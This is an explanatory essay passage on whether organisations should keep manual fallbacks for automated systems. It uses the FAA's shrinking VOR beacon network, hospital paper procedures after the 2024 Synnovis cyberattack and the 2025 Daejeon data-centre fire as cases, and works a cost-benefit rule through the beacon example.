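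The beacon network is useful only to pilots with a working receiver and enough practice. The FAA advises pilots to fly a beacon approach regularly and warns them not to load it into the GPS, because the practice is meant to prepare them for a GPS failure. But the FAA doesn't require every aircraft to carry a receiver. Private aircraft with WAAS, a more reliable form of GPS, may fly without any other means of navigation. If the satellites failed, their pilots would depend on air traffic controllers for help.

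By 2026 the plan had stalled. Deborah Lawrence, who manages the FAA's navigation programmes, reported in April that the agency would close the beacon programme in July for lack of funds (Lawrence (2026), in *FAA Navigation Programs Update*). The FAA had removed 215 of a planned 303 beacons, so roughly 680 of the 896 remained. Most of the beacons and related equipment were more than 30 years old, and the FAA had no contract to buy new beacons. Its options included taking parts from some beacons to repair others.

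The country therefore has more beacons than it planned to keep, but backup coverage still has gaps. The FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026) reports that test flights found weaker coverage than expected, the programme was ending early and many beacons were out of service. It recommends shading the gaps on charts because pilots could not reasonably be expected to locate them themselves.

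The FAA also suspended a programme to replace the ageing equipment in March 2025 and gave government auditors no estimate of when it might resume, according to *FAA Navigation Aid Safety Rating Overruled, DOT OIG Audit Shows* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a blog's account of the audit. The agency is still adapting to earlier removals. In December 2026 it proposed changes to the controlled airspace around Minneapolis and St Paul after a local beacon closed (Walsh, *FAA Proposes Airspace Changes Around Minneapolis-St. Paul Airports*, 2026).

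### When hospitals and governments fell back on paper

An organisation can lose much of its capacity even when its paper methods still work. On 3 June 2024 criminals attacked the computers of Synnovis, which runs laboratories for several London hospitals. Staff went back to paper requests and printed results, and they processed far fewer tests and matched donated blood to patients more slowly than usual. Doctors so relied more on type O blood, which almost anyone can receive, and the national blood service had to appeal for donors.

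NHS England counted 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures that the two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed. King's College Hospital later reported that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death. The postponement figures measure delayed care, but not how many tests staff completed on paper or how often staff made mistakes.

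In other hospitals, the paper procedure itself was missing or unused. In 2018 Ethan Larsen and colleagues searched 80,381 safety reports from US hospitals and found 76 that described incidents while electronic records were down. In 35 of them, staff had no backup procedure or didn't follow it. Staff successfully followed a backup procedure in only 21. People file such reports mainly when something has gone wrong, so the true success rate is probably higher. Almost half of the incidents involved laboratory orders and results, often because staff had trouble identifying patients or passing on information.

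A fire at a state data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, on 26 September 2025 took 647 government systems offline. Local offices accepted some applications on paper, and bereaved families had to contact crematoria directly because the national booking system was down. The fire also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files on a shared drive that had no backup. One ministry had told its staff to keep all their work there. Officials might be able to recover some final versions from a separate system where they had filed them, but drafts and working notes were lost.

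An office can find many of these weaknesses by running a drill. Its staff could switch off the AI form reader and the case database for a morning and process that day's urgent claims on paper. They would learn whether they have enough blank forms, whether they can still get to the phone list, and how many claims they can finish. Someone should then check the awards against the usual calculation, because a fast manual process is inadequate if it underpays people.

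### Deciding whether a fallback is worth its cost

Keeping a fallback is a recurring expense, like storing old wills or running two payroll systems. A simple rule is to keep it if:

C < p × L

Here C is the fallback's yearly cost, p is the chance of needing it in a given year, and L is the loss it would prevent. L should exclude the cost of delays that would happen even with the fallback.

The following example applies the rule to 590 beacons. The costs come from the FAA's 2011 estimates, assuming the remaining beacons cost as much as the average one. The chance and the loss are invented.

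1. Operating one beacon costs about $110 million / 967, or $114,000 a year. For 590 beacons, that is $67 million.
2. Replacing one costs about $1 billion / 967, or just over $1 million. Replacing all 590 once every 30 years costs about $20 million a year.
3. The yearly cost C is therefore about $87 million.
4. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year of a widespread GPS failure, in which the beacons would prevent $5 billion of losses. Then p × L is $150 million.

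Based on these figures, the FAA should keep the beacons. But step 4 assumes that the beacons will work and that pilots can use them. If the probability that both are true is only r, the right-hand side becomes p × r × L.

| Yearly chance of failure | Chance that the backup works | Loss prevented per year, on average | Worth $87 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | $150 million | Yes |
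| 3% | 50% | $75 million | No |
| 1% | 100% | $50 million | No |
| 10% | 50% | $250 million | Yes |

In the second row, the FAA would pay the full price of the network for half the backup it could provide. It could close the network or spend more to improve it. Raising r from 50% to 100% would be worth $75 million a year, so repairs and pilot training would pay for themselves if they cost less than that.

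The rule also leaves out any value a manual method has as a check. A hospital that keeps staff skilled at counting cells by hand can use them to test its analysers every year, even if the analysers never fail. The hospital should add that benefit to the right-hand side.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that closing a fallback is as easy to reverse as keeping it. Suppose the chance of a GPS failure is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2.5% a year. The average is 1.5%, so the beacons would prevent an expected $75 million of losses a year, and the rule favours closing them. But suppose better evidence will show which figure is right in two years. Keeping the beacons until then costs about $12 million a year more than they are worth, or about $25 million in total. If the chance turns out to be 2.5%, keeping them is worth about $38 million a year more than it costs. Since the odds of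 that are even, the expected gain over 20 years is roughly $375 million. Waiting is therefore worthwhile unless the FAA could quickly rebuild the beacons after closing them.

An office can train new clerks in months and perhaps buy new beacons in years, but it can never recover a paper form it has destroyed. When the estimated costs and benefits of keeping a fallback are close, the office has more reason to delay removing it if the loss would be harder to reverse.

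The numbers are often guesses. In this example, the beacons pay for themselves if the yearly chance of failure is above about 1.75%. Past experience can't settle whether it is, because thirty years without a failure would be consistent with any yearly chance up to about 10%, by the same calculation auditors use for small samples with no errors. Causes are also hard to foresee. The FAA traced the fault that halted US air traffic in November 2026 to a contractor's installation of a single router (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Zeroing In On Cause of ATC System Failure*). A practical approach is to calculate the break-even chance and ask whether anyone can confidently say that the real one is lower.

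The organisation that pays for a fallback may also not be the one that suffers without it. Daily Press' *Delta County Board opposes FAA proposal to decommission VOR approach* (2026) reports that a county board in Michigan objected on safety grounds when the FAA proposed to withdraw a beacon-based landing procedure at its airport. The FAA would save the upkeep, while local pilots would lose an option in bad weather. The county doesn't pay for the upkeep, so it has little reason to ask whether the procedure is worth the money. A benefits office has the opposite incentive, because closing its paper process saves wages while claimants bear most of the losses from late payments. Its managers need to include those losses in L, but may not unless someone outside the office requires it.

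### The case for retiring fallbacks

An organisation that pays for two systems may end up running both badly. According to *VOR Minimum Operational Network*, an account by the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA concluded that it could not afford to keep the full ground network and also build the satellite-based system. Money for old equipment could instead buy a second data centre, a spare supplier or better protection against jamming. These can prevent or shorten a failure, and they don't depend on staff remembering a method they rarely use.

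Practising without AI can also harm patients. A US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies found that an AI tool raised adenoma detection whatever the doctor's skill (Calafiore 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before AI was introduced and 39.5% with it. If that difference is typical, such doctors will miss polyps in about eight more patients per 100 when they practise without AI. A hospital may do better to have doctors practise on recorded examinations, and to postpone non-urgent appointments if the tool fails.

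Many services can also get through a short failure without a full manual process. A benefits office could repeat last month's payments and correct them later. It would need a recent list of payments stored somewhere else, but keeping that list is far cheaper than keeping enough clerks to recalculate every award. Repeating payments doesn't help new claimants, so the office would still need a few people who can assess urgent claims by hand.

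A neglected backup is dangerous because people rely on it. A pilot who expects a signal may set off into weather she would otherwise avoid, and a hospital with a binder of paper procedures may see no need for a second server. Both would be safer if they knew that the backup didn't work. This is a reason to maintain backups rather than abandon them, since the London laboratories would have been worse off with no paper process at all. An organisation that won't pay to test its fallback should close it openly, warn the people who depend on it and give them time to arrange something else. Until it closes the fallback, it should at least show them where the gaps are, as the proposed shading on pilots' charts would.
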